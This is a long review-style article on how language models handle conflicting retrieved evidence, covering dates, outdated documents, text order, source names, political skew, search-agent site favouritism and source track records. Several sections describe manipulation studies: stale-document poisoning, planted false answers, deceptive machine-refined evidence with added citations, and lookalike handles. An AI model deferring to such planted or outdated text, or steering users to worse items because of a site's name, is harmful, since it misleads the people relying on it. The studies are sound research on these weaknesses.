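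The top ten passages in the second ranking were newer on average than in the first, by 0.8 years for the least affected model and 4.8 years for the most affected. One passage moved 95 places. A second experiment took pairs of equally relevant passages and gave the one a model had preferred a date in 1980 and the other a date in 2025. Qwen2.5-72B then switched its preference in 8.9% of pairs, and LLaMA3-8B did so in 25.2%.

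These figures probably overstate the preference for new dates. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer on average. Some of the preferences between pairs might also have flipped if both passages had received the same date, but the study reports no such comparison. It also did not separate questions whose answers change over time from those with fixed answers, so some of the shift may have been justified.

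*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) used a tighter design and found a different error. The researchers gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each marked with its revision date and a collection date, the day software supposedly fetched the copy. Fetching an old version today doesn't make its contents any newer, so the collection date should be irrelevant. In one example, the question was which team Jordan Harris played for on July 16, 2025.

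| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Date of revision | August 30, 2024 | July 8, 2025 |
| Collection date, first condition | July 17, 2025 | July 16, 2025 |
| Collection date, second condition | July 16, 2025 | July 17, 2025 |

The expected answer is the Bruins in both conditions. Yet across 595 pages and five models, accuracy was 38 to 51 percentage points lower in the second condition. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%, mostly because it gave the outdated answer.

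The models seem to have favoured whichever version had a collection date matching the date in the question. A preference for the latest collection date can't explain the results, because in the second condition the older version has the earlier one. When the researchers used the question date and the day before it as collection dates, so that the matching date was the later one, accuracy still fell by 29 to 40 points. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy fell by 38 to 51 points even when the models were told to ignore collection dates. But when both collection dates fell months after the date in the question, swapping them changed accuracy by at most 6 points.

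Stronger models largely avoid this mistake, and turning on step-by-step reasoning cut Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30 points to 11. The swap lowered the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on the Wikipedia pages by about 2 points or less. At high reasoning effort, both models were right every time on invented records, where the five original models lost more than 90 points. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points but rarely switched to the outdated value. Of its 256 answers in the harder condition, 220 matched the right value exactly, and another 35 included it with extra text or alongside the outdated value.

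### Outdated documents

A publication date also doesn't show when a document stopped applying. A medical guideline from 2015 may still apply, while one from last year may already have been replaced. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed, in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They gave models one document with the old answer and counted how often it overturned an answer the model had got right without it.

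With no instruction to trust the document, this happened for 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document raised the rates to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly without a document, but it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given a single outdated one. The models had no current document to compare with the outdated one, so the test shows how strongly they defer to outdated text, but not how they choose between conflicting documents.

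To isolate the role of dates, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the reversals and changed only the date for which the model had to answer, so that the old document's advice was still in force on one date and superseded on the other. This made little difference to the answers. Once the input also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched correctly in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table.

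The models' weak response to dates alone is partly reasonable, since nothing in the old document shows that a replacement exists. The large models could apply the right rule once they had the necessary fact. Their preference for newer information was then justified, because it depended on whether the old answer still held.

Web pages often don't say that they are outdated. The DRQA benchmark, described in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), imitates this with outdated documents that have an older date but no "archived" label. Official documents can be more explicit. For example, a customs notice may state the rate it replaces and the day the change takes effect. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested nine models with 3,050 questions about 644 such documents from Bangladesh. The models were much better at finding the version that applied than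 at rejecting versions that didn't.

Adding a current page doesn't cancel the harm from an old one. In *HoH* (2025), models did fairly well with only current passages and substantially worse when outdated passages were added. They did worse with only outdated passages than with no relevant passage.

Ranking recent pages higher before the model reads them can help if their dates are right. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking rule that combined relevance with recency on sets of one current and two outdated documents. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make the outdated documents rank higher.

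### Order, length and fluency

The order in which software pastes passages into the input affects a model's answer, even though order is evidence of which passage is right only if the software has sorted them by quality. The effect doesn't always go in the same direction. In Naphade's tests with balanced evidence, models stuck to their original answer more often when the passage that agreed with it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B the difference was 3.5%. An earlier experiment summarised in *MillStone* found that larger models favoured later pieces of evidence. A developer therefore can't correct for order with a fixed rule, but running the question in both orders would show whether the answer depends on it.

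A claim's position within its passage also matters. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a false answer near the beginning, middle or end of a passage and tested fifteen systems. Their "misleading rate" is a deference rate, the share of questions a model answered correctly before the false material was added and then answered with the false value. On one set of trivia questions, when models were told to prioritize the documents, the rate averaged 31.4% for the beginning, 30.3% for the middle and 37.0% for the end. The ranking was the same on two other datasets.

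Position affected some models more than others. GPT-5.6's misleading rate stayed close to 20% wherever the false answer appeared, while Qwen3.8-Max's rose from 16% when the false answer came at the beginning to 27% when it came at the end. The instructions had a larger effect than position. Telling models to trust the documents even when they seemed mistaken, instead of letting them fall back on their own knowledge, raised the average misleading rate by 11 to 13.5 points, depending on the dataset.

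*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models use long texts less effectively but also treat longer passages as more credible. In Hagström and colleagues' real web data, Llama 3.1 8B followed long passages that refuted a claim less than shorter ones, which suggests that the first effect was stronger for those passages. In ConflictingQA, adding more on-topic information to a paragraph didn't make it more convincing to models either.

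Fluent writing may give a passage a slight advantage, at least with older models, since LLaMA-2 Chat tended to prefer paragraphs with low perplexity. Text written by a language model usually has low perplexity, so it might benefit too. Hagström and colleagues saw the largest shifts in a dataset where ChatGPT had written some of the supporting passages. But those passages also agreed with what language models tend to have learned already, which could explain the shifts just as well.

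Machine-written falsehoods can also contain citations and dates. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) put pieces of deceptive evidence through five rounds of refinement. The share that mentioned a source rose from 0.8% to 28.2%, and the share that mentioned a time rose from 3.8% to 45.8%. The texts also more than doubled in length, which left more room for such details. Anyone writing a false page can easily add a reference or a date, so neither deserves much weight until someone has checked it.

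## Which named sources and source types models prefer

A source label can be informative because some sources are right more often than others, although it is as easy to add as a date or a citation. A model with no information about a bridge might reasonably favour a government register over a travel blog based on the name alone. To measure how much names matter, researchers keep the content fixed and change the source name.

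### Invented agencies, newspapers and people

Schuster and colleagues wanted to measure models' general assumptions about kinds of source, so they avoided real names and facts that a model might already have learned. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset and described each one in a table. They then changed one entry at a time, such as a date of birth, to an equally plausible value. This produced 7,440 pairs of tables that differ in a single fact.

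The sources were fictional too. Government agencies had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", and newspaper names combined an invented place with a common title such as "Herald". Social media users had handles like @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals had ordinary names.

Each model read two tables and a question, then had to choose answer A or B. The researchers recorded the probability of each letter instead of letting the model write an answer. To cancel out the effect of order, they showed every pair both ways round. The measure of source preference is

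$$\mathrm{SP} = P(A \mid \text{tables with labels}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without labels})$$

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when the tables have no source labels, and 62% when the researchers attribute A to a civil registry and B to a social media user. The source preference is then 12 percentage points in favour of the registry. Subtracting the unlabelled probability removes any preference for A that is unrelated to the source.

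The researchers tested 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Overall, government sources ranked first and newspapers second, with people and social media users roughly tied for third. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instruction or changed the answer symbols.

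The size of the preference depended on the comparison. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, preferred a government table over one marked "No source available" by 29.6 points, but over a social media user's table by only 3.4 points. For this model, having any source seems to have mattered much more than having an official one. Some of that effect may come from the words "No source available", which sound like a warning. When the researchers left the source label blank instead, most models favoured institutions less strongly, and the names of individuals had mixed effects. Repeating the social media user's table was enough to reverse the preference for government.

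Abstaining is the sensible response to two equally plausible tables with no sources. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it little probability. The average was 0.2% for OLMo-2 7B and 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, though it reached 59.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. Adding source labels had no consistent effect. It lowered Qwen2.5-32B's average to 45.8% but raised Qwen2.5-14B's from 46.2% to 55.9%. With the option available, 11 of the 13 models still ranked the source types in the same order, so the forced choice doesn't explain their preferences. However, these are older models that answered with a single symbol and no reasoning, and a current model that reasons first might behave differently.

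### Real outlets, journals and shops

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with the names of real news outlets, academic journals and online shops. Ten were small open models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, and the other two were the lighter versions of GPT-4.1. For news, the models chose which of two equivalent generated stories had better journalism. For journals, they chose which of two paraphrases of the same research abstract was more suitable for a seminar. For shops, they chose which product to buy when the descriptions were identical and only the shop names differed.

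The larger models had clear preferences and mostly agreed with each other, while the smallest had almost no preference. The preferences also depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries.

Matching the journal to the subject is better than giving each source a single reliability score, but the models didn't always do it. For papers in computational linguistics, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation.

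### Handles and web addresses

Many of the models that Khan and colleagues tested ranked sources similarly whether the input identified them by name, web address or social media handle. The rankings matched less closely when a handle didn't look much like the name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in only 53% of those that used @apfactcheck and 51% of those that used the web address of that account. The organisation's own web address didn't cause the same drop.

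If models connect a handle to an outlet mainly because the two look alike, a forger could choose a handle that resembles a famous newspaper's name and benefit from its reputation. Khan and colleagues warn about this but did not test fake handles. A real outlet with an obscure handle may also lose the benefit of its own reputation.

For unknown individuals, Schuster and colleagues compared handles built from a first and last name, such as @Joshua_Reyes, with random ones. Some models slightly preferred the name-based handles and others slightly preferred the random ones, although earlier research had found that people trust name-based handles more.

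### Popularity and other credentials

Schuster and colleagues also added circulation figures to their invented newspapers and follower counts to their social media users. All 13 models tended to favour the more popular source. To check that the models weren't just responding to larger numbers, the researchers relabelled the newspaper figures as article IDs, and the preference disappeared.

Popularity is at best a rough guide to accuracy, as *Knowledge-Based Trust* notes about gossip sites. Personal characteristics had only weak effects, with most models slightly favouring people with academic titles, older people and women. Most models also slightly favoured newspapers from the same place as the subject of the question.

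Khan and colleagues got less consistent results when they replaced the names of real sources with only a credential. Models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* articles from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. But some models preferred news outlets with more followers, while others preferred outlets with fewer. Models also often treated a source's age differently depending on whether the input gave it in years or as a founding date. Both forms give the same information, so a preference for older or newer sources can't justify the difference.

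The two studies' findings about followers differ, possibly because Schuster and colleagues asked which of two facts was correct, while Khan and colleagues asked which article showed better journalism.

### Political leanings

The website AllSides rates the political leanings of news outlets and collects left, centre and right coverage of the same event. For 3,855 of these events, Khan and colleagues had models choose the article that best met journalistic standards. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the names and left the articles unchanged, the choices largely followed the names. An article from a right-leaning outlet was chosen much more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

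Telling models to ignore their preconceptions about outlets had little effect on the skew and sometimes increased it. The cause of the skew is unclear. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of training text for documents that mentioned both an outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer but ranked high.

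Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, measured which articles models cite when they write an answer. Their 1,340 questions each came with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article about the same event. They calculated

$$\mathrm{CPI} = \frac{\text{left citations} - \text{right citations}}{\text{left citations} + \text{right citations}} \times 100\%$$

Five models scored between 4.97% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 10.64% (Qwen2.5-14B), a modest but consistent skew toward left-leaning articles. At 10.64%, about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article. Conventional retrieval programs scored between -2.8% and 1.6% on the same articles.

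Names again accounted for most of the effect. Models leaned slightly to the left when the names were removed, and swapping the names nearly reversed the original skew. GPT-4o could classify an outlet's political leaning with 99.8% accuracy from its name, but only 63.6% from the text of an article. Instructions to be unbiased generally made the skew worse. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had more success with prompts optimised by software to reduce a measured bias. Removing names would be simpler, but Dai and colleagues reject this because it would also hide which sources are reputable.

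A narrower test in *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) gave models a list of ten news sources to draw on. From the list, ChatGPT and Claude most often cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN, and rarely cited Fox News or the *New York Post*. But ChatGPT went outside the list 24.9% of the time, Claude 62.5% and Gemini 99.4%, so Gemini's leaning is harder to judge.

None of these studies shows how much of the skew is unjustified. If the left-leaning outlets in a sample were more accurate on average, a model that favoured accurate outlets would also favour left-leaning ones. Dai and colleagues checked that their articles were equally relevant, but not that the outlets were equally reliable. *Wikipedia's news sources show a moderate liberal leaning* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of Wikipedia's citations in which the lean remained after the researchers accounted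 for reliability. Doing the same analysis on models' citations would be much more informative than measuring the lean again.

### Search agents and the sites they favour

In most of the tests so far, researchers gave the model two or three texts. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues instead let 12 search agents run their own web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. The study included newer models such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash.

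An agent might favour a site simply because its items are better. To control for this, Song and colleagues compared only items that met the same requirements in the user's request, as judged by a model that wasn't shown where the items came from. They also rotated each list of results so that every item appeared in every position. From these comparisons they estimated how much more often an agent selects a site's items than those of an average site.

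All 12 agents favoured some sites and avoided others in each domain. Of the 144 combinations of an agent and one of the 12 most common sites, 110 showed a statistically clear preference for or against the site. The median was 15 points above average for the favoured sites and 18 points below for the avoided ones. All 12 agents favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer.

These preferences were strong enough to override the user's request. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent picked the worse item a median of 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed.

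The site's identity caused at least part of this preference. Hiding addresses and site names weakened it, and restoring the address alone brought back most of the effect. When the researchers swapped the sites shown for two equally suitable items, every agent chose an item more often when it appeared under the favoured site. For shopping, the difference ranged from 19 to 65 points.

Song and colleagues also showed how training can produce such a preference. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products labelled with invented shops. One shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the pairs. After training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when the two products were equally good. When the name appeared on the better product in half the training pairs, the rate stayed near 50%.

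These effects may be larger or smaller for contradictory facts, because choosing a hotel is different from deciding which of two dates is right. Still, the study suggests that source preferences aren't limited to small, old models, since newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences. Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models than in smaller ones, as did Dai and colleagues.

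### Tool results and the look of analysis

Where a claim appears in the input can also act as a kind of label. For example, an agent might write an unchecked guess in its notes and later retrieve it as an official-looking record. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5 in August 2026. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item or abstain, and the only code in its input was wrong.

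| Where the wrong code appeared | Times the model gave it |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22, then 0 of 24 in a repeat |
| A tool result | 14 of 24, then 7 of 24 in a repeat |
| A tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| A tool result the user had announced in advance | 57 of 60 |
| Plain text the user had announced in advance | 60 of 60 |

Plain text worked just as well as tool results once the user had announced both records and told the model to inspect them, even though the first few rows seem to show that tool results have special authority. Bronder concludes that the whole arrangement of the messages matters and that tool results have no demonstrated authority of their own. The model also had no evidence that the code was wrong, so giving it may simply have been a sensible way to complete the task. In a separate run where the model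 could check the code with a reliable tool, it always did and never gave a wrong code.

A source's confident presentation can matter more to models than its position. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources, including a senior authority and an outside institution, estimated a figure such as customer retention. One source disagreed with the other three. When it gave only a number, models named it the most credible in 7% to 36% of cases. When it added a plausible method and statistics, the range rose to 78% to 100%. The range was nearly as high, at 76% to 100%, when the statistics were impossible for the sample size, although a description of methods is a good reason to give a source more weight only if the methods are sound.

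### When a preference is justified

A source's reputation is legitimate evidence when it predicts accuracy, and the log-odds rule determines how much weight it should get. If the register is 90% reliable and a blog is 60% reliable, as before, and only two years are possible, the odds are 6 to 1 for the register's answer, or about 86%. The source labels should therefore move a model 36 points from an even split. Gemma-3-4B's 3.4-point preference for government over social media users would be much too weak if those sources differed as much in reliability. However, the registry of Silverbine Heights has no track record, so the right shift in that experiment is unknown.

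A source's name should count only as evidence about what the rest of the input leaves unknown. If a shop usually has low prices, its name is useful evidence when a listing omits the price, but it adds no information about price once both listings state the same one. Song and colleagues tested this by adding an identical price to both products, and all five models they tried then chose the favoured shop less often. The reduction was 28 points for Tulu-3-8B but under 3 for Qwen3.5-27B, which still chose the favoured shop about 94% of the time. Some of the remaining preference could reflect other details the listings omitted, such as delivery or returns, so not all of it is clearly bias.

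The same reasoning makes the AllSides results look worse than the results for medical journals. Khan and colleagues told the models to look for an article that was well written, informative and unbiased, and a model can judge much of that from the text. An outlet's name can be evidence of work the text doesn't show, such as whether a reporter checked a quotation, but it shouldn't largely decide which text is better written. The name should have more influence when a model has to decide which of two reported death tolls to believe.

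Source labels can bias models even when they have little or no bearing on whether a claim is true. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. All four agreed less when the researchers attributed the statements to Chinese individuals, and the effect was strongest in DeepSeek's model.

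A general preference for institutions is harder to judge. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but they note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible than the official account. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Always ranking newspapers above individuals would give the wrong result in that case.

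Better tests would record which source the model should follow. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes varying dates, provenance and instructions while keeping the candidate answers the same, then counting how often a model changes its answer when it should and when it shouldn't. A model that just defers to official-sounding names would change its answer in both cases.

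## When models recognise the reliable source but do not follow it

Many models can name the source that has been right more often but still answer as if its record weren't there. That record is much better evidence of reliability than the source's name, which is only a rough guide.

### The swap test

Zhang, Jiang and Lu measured this gap in *What Counts as Evidence?* They wrote 500 fictional scenarios about everyday facts, such as where an object is, who has a task or which version of a program is in use. The main results come from the 300 scenarios with the tightest controls.

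One scenario asks whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet at 14:00. The model reads the following evidence:

- A trusted record gives the binder's cabinet at 10:00.
- Source 1 reports the upper cabinet and source 2 reports the lower one. Each relies on its own original record, such as a photograph that shows only part of the binder's identifying tag.
- Each source made eight earlier reports that someone later checked. Source 1 was right seven times and source 2 four times.

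The model then has to choose the cabinet that the evidence supports better. In a second version of the scenario, the researchers exchange the two track records and change nothing else. The swap effect is

$$\Delta = P(\text{lower} \mid \text{source 2 has the better record}) - P(\text{lower} \mid \text{source 1 has the better record})$$

where each $P$ is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses source 2's answer. A model that always follows the better source scores 100 percentage points, and a model that never changes its choice scores 0.

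In a separate request, the researchers ask the model which source had the higher proportion of correct reports. The model answers each question without seeing its answer to the other.

Under the log-odds rule, a source that is right seven times out of eight multiplies the odds of its answer by 7, while a source that is right half the time leaves them unchanged. If nothing else favoured either cabinet, the odds would be 7 to 1 for the upper cabinet in the first version and for the lower one in the second. A model that picks the more probable answer would then switch its answer between versions every time.

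### How far the models moved

The researchers tested 13 models and measured their responses to other features in the same way. The table gives results for seven of the models. Every column of figures except the first shows how many percentage points the model's choices moved, regardless of direction.

| Model | Named the better source | Track records swapped | Separate original records instead of a shared one | Report describes 12:00 instead of 08:00 | Order of the text reversed |
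|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

All seven models could name the better source almost every time, but how much their choices depended on the track record ranged from not at all to completely. Qwen3.8-27B changed none of its choices after the swap, while GPT-6 Sol changed all 300.

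A model with a small swap effect can still respond to other kinds of evidence. GPT-5.4 barely responded to track records but moved 70 points depending on whether the reports came from separate original records. GPT-6 Sol did the reverse. However, it moved 42 points in another test of shared origins, so these figures depend on how the reports are arranged.

Claude Opus 4.7's swap effect also varied with the subject, from 21 points for questions about versions to 52 points for questions about locations. Each group had only about 25 scenarios, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Rewriting the material in more natural prose made little difference overall. In 80 scenarios rewritten this way, the swap effect was 0 points for Qwen3.8-27B, 16 for GPT-5.4, 28 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 for GPT-6 Sol.

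Misreading the records doesn't explain the low scores. When the researchers counted only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had correctly named the better source in both versions, its swap effect was still 0.7 points. However, it could give both sources' exact counts only 54.5% of the time, and it never recognised when two sources had equal records. A model that knows which source is better, but not by how much, might reasonably make only a small adjustment. This explanation doesn't apply to GPT-5.4, which gave a source's exact count 95% of the time.

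The comparison between companies is less reliable because the Qwen models ran without step-by-step reasoning, while the models accessed through commercial services ran with their providers' settings. Reasoning may explain part of the difference between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of these differences. When the researchers added a trusted record of the binder's location at 14:00, all seven models answered correctly at least about 97% of the time.

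### Restating the facts and adding a rule

The researchers then tried to increase the influence of the track records without adding any evidence. They gave three Qwen models extra text just before the final question in all 500 scenarios. The table shows the swap effect in percentage points.

| Text added | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
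| The relevant facts, restated in a paragraph | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts and a general rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, the independence of the reports and the time of the events, and not to count repeats as confirmation or rely on the order of the text. It didn't favour either answer or specify how much weight each factor should get.

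Restating the facts helped both larger models, and adding the rule helped much more. Organising the facts by source had little effect on the use of track records. The two larger models could evidently apply the record when something in the input indicated that it mattered.

The rule didn't make Qwen3.5-9B use track records, but it did increase the model's response to whether two reports came from separate records, from 36 to 58 points. The researchers tested Qwen3.8-27B only in a smaller experiment, where they added the exact counts to the input of several Qwen models. Qwen3.8-27B still never changed its choice, whereas Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect rose from 0.3 to 21.7 points. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on its successor.

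The irrelevant text reduced the effect of text order from 42 to 16 points in Qwen3.5-27B but raised it from 17 to 35 points in Qwen3.5-9B. Without this control, the researchers might have credited the restated facts with changes that any extra text would have caused.

The restated facts were also complete and correct, because the researchers took them from their own scenario specifications. For web pages, someone would first have to establish each source's track record and trace where its claims came from.

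### Should the models have switched?

One objection to the swap test is that its scenarios have no single correct answer. The researchers accept this and mark a choice as wrong only when a trusted record settles the question.

The 10:00 record can make it reasonable for a model to keep the same answer. Suppose that record places the binder in the upper cabinet, and binders move so rarely that the odds start at 10 to 1 for that cabinet. If the source with the better track record then reports the lower cabinet, the odds fall to 10 to 7, which still favours the upper one. The upper cabinet is the better answer in both versions, so a model that never switches is right.

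Less extreme starting odds would also be enough. Eight reports are a short track record, and the formula from Huang and colleagues gives a source that got seven of eight right a reliability of 0.8. That source's report then multiplies the odds by 4 instead of 7. The incomplete tag weakens the report further, because the photograph might show a different binder.

By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Sol's score of 100 doesn't prove that it weighs sources well. If objects in these scenarios rarely move, always following the better source would be a mistake.

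The measure also counts only changes of answer. A model could lower its probability for the upper cabinet from 95% to 60% after the swap and still score zero. A score of zero means the swap never changed the answer, but the track record may still have had some influence.

However, these arguments don't defend every model, because no starting odds can justify Qwen3.5-27B's combination of results. Somebody who expects binders to stay put should hold that view regardless of which paragraph comes first, but the model moved 44 points when the order of the text changed and less than 1 point when the track records did. It also moved much further after the swap once the researchers had repeated facts already in its input.

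The case against Qwen3.8-27B is less clear, since changing the text order shifted its results by only 8 points and adding the exact counts had no effect. It may treat the 10:00 record as more reliable than any later report. But in the test of event times, it accepted a later report over that record in at least 44% of cases, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

If the test stated how often binders move, each scenario would have a correct answer, and the results could distinguish justified caution from neglect of the track record. The existing test still shows that asking a model which source is better won't reveal whether that source will affect its answer. It also shows that two models with the same evidence and the same opinion of the sources can regularly reach different conclusions.

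### Preferences on request and in practice

The same gap appears when the only evidence about a source is its name. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models questions such as which of two invented sources was more credible, without presenting any conflicting facts. They used 20 wordings and 15 kinds of comparison, including newspapers against private individuals and older people against younger ones. They then compared the answers with the preferences the models had shown when choosing between contradictory tables.

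This gave 195 model-comparison pairs. In 139 of them, the model's preference when asked directly was in the same direction as its choices and significantly stronger. In 38, or about one in five, the model's choices showed a significant preference in one direction, but it had a significant preference in the other when asked directly. For example, only Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people over older ones in their choices, and both reversed this when asked directly.

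The stronger preferences aren't surprising, because the direct question gives the model only the two names to judge by. The reversals are more of a problem for anyone who wants to audit a model by questioning it. Direct questions also make the models look more alike than they are. On a scale where 1 means all models rank the options identically, agreement was 0.77 for the direct questions and 0.59 for the choices.

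Khan and colleagues also asked their models to choose directly between real news outlets, journals and shops, and compared these rankings with those from the labelled articles and products. The preferences were again stronger in the direct questions. The match between the two rankings varied widely across models and kinds of source. GPT-4.1-Mini, for instance, favoured news outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but favoured those with more followers when choosing articles. The researchers conclude that an audit has to resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.

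A model's stated confidence is also an imperfect guide to its accuracy. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions along with evidence for the answers. In one comparison, the evidence came either from a reputable authority or from a weaker source, such as an anonymous online post. Evidence from the authority raised the models' stated confidence but didn't always improve their accuracy. Both versions contained the correct answer, so the weaker source may often have been enough for the models to answer correctly.

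### Rejecting an answer and then adopting it

A model can also fail to act on its judgement of a claim. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) had each of 12 models solve a problem alone, judge whether a proposed answer was valid, and solve the problem after a user or a software tool had supplied that answer.

One set of problems consisted of logic puzzles, each with a list of yes-or-no variables and a list of rules. Checking a proposed solution only means going through the rules one by one, while finding a solution is much harder. When a user or tool supplied an invalid solution, the models adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. When Kawada and Kellis instead asked the models to judge whether the same solutions were valid, and let them work through the problem before answering, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90% of them. Each model still adopted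 93% to 100% of the solutions it had itself rejected, including Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every invalid solution and adopted them all.

These rejection rates overstate how well the models check solutions, because all the solutions in that check were invalid and a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored perfectly. In a fairer test of individual rules, which included both valid and invalid cases, 11 models scored between 67% and 100%, where guessing would give 50%. So most models could check the solutions to some extent, but some were far from reliable.

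The judgement and the final answer also came from separate requests. The simplest explanation is that models often don't check unless asked. On later problems in physics and molecular biology, ten of the 12 models typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) available for working. Gemma-4-31B used more on some of these problems. It adopted wrong answers 93% of the time when it had to reply briefly, but 21% of the time in the third of cases where it worked longest.

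How hard an answer is to check also seems to matter. Across the science problems, models adopted 42% to 99% of the answers they had rejected. Correctly rejecting an answer clearly made models less likely to adopt it only in the task with the easiest check, comparing two strands of DNA position by position.

Another experiment suggests that a model can carry the result of a check internally without using it. The correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. If a calculator returns 138, the last digit alone shows that it is wrong, whereas 137 is wrong but has the right last digit. Kawada and Kellis could tell these two kinds of wrong answer apart from a model's internal activity, with 84% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B and 75% for Gemma-4-E4B. They then altered the part of the activity that carried this distinction. Gemma's acceptance of proposed answers rose from 37% to 53% across the range of alterations.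 Llama's hardly changed, even though the distinction was at least as clear in its activity.

These results apply only loosely to contradictory documents. Each test pitted one proposed answer against whatever the model would have produced alone, with no second document. The problems were also synthetic and had exact answers, so logic could show that a proposed solution broke a rule, which it can't do for a factual error such as the wrong opening year for a bridge. Kawada and Kellis say that the frequency of such failures in deployed scientific systems is still unknown.

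One of the paper's findings is more relevant to documents than the others, because it fits the earlier evidence that models prefer outside text consistent with their stored knowledge. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer to an arithmetic problem 65% of the time, but accepted other comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time.

If a developer has a model rate each retrieved page in one request and then answer from all the pages in another, even a correct low rating may have no effect on the answer. It would be safer for the software to remove low-rated pages before the model answers, although this would discard good evidence if the model had wrongly given it a low rating.

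## How repeated and copied reports are counted

A copied report adds no new evidence, so a model should weigh an answer by how many independent sources support it. In experiments, many models are influenced more by how often the answer appears in their input.

### Two sources or one source twice

Schuster and colleagues used the fictional facts and sources from their other tests to separate the effect of agreement from that of repetition. A government agency's table gave one answer and a social media user's table gave another. The researchers then added support for the social media answer in one of three ways.

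| Arrangement | Users who agree | Times their table appears | Average shift in source preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

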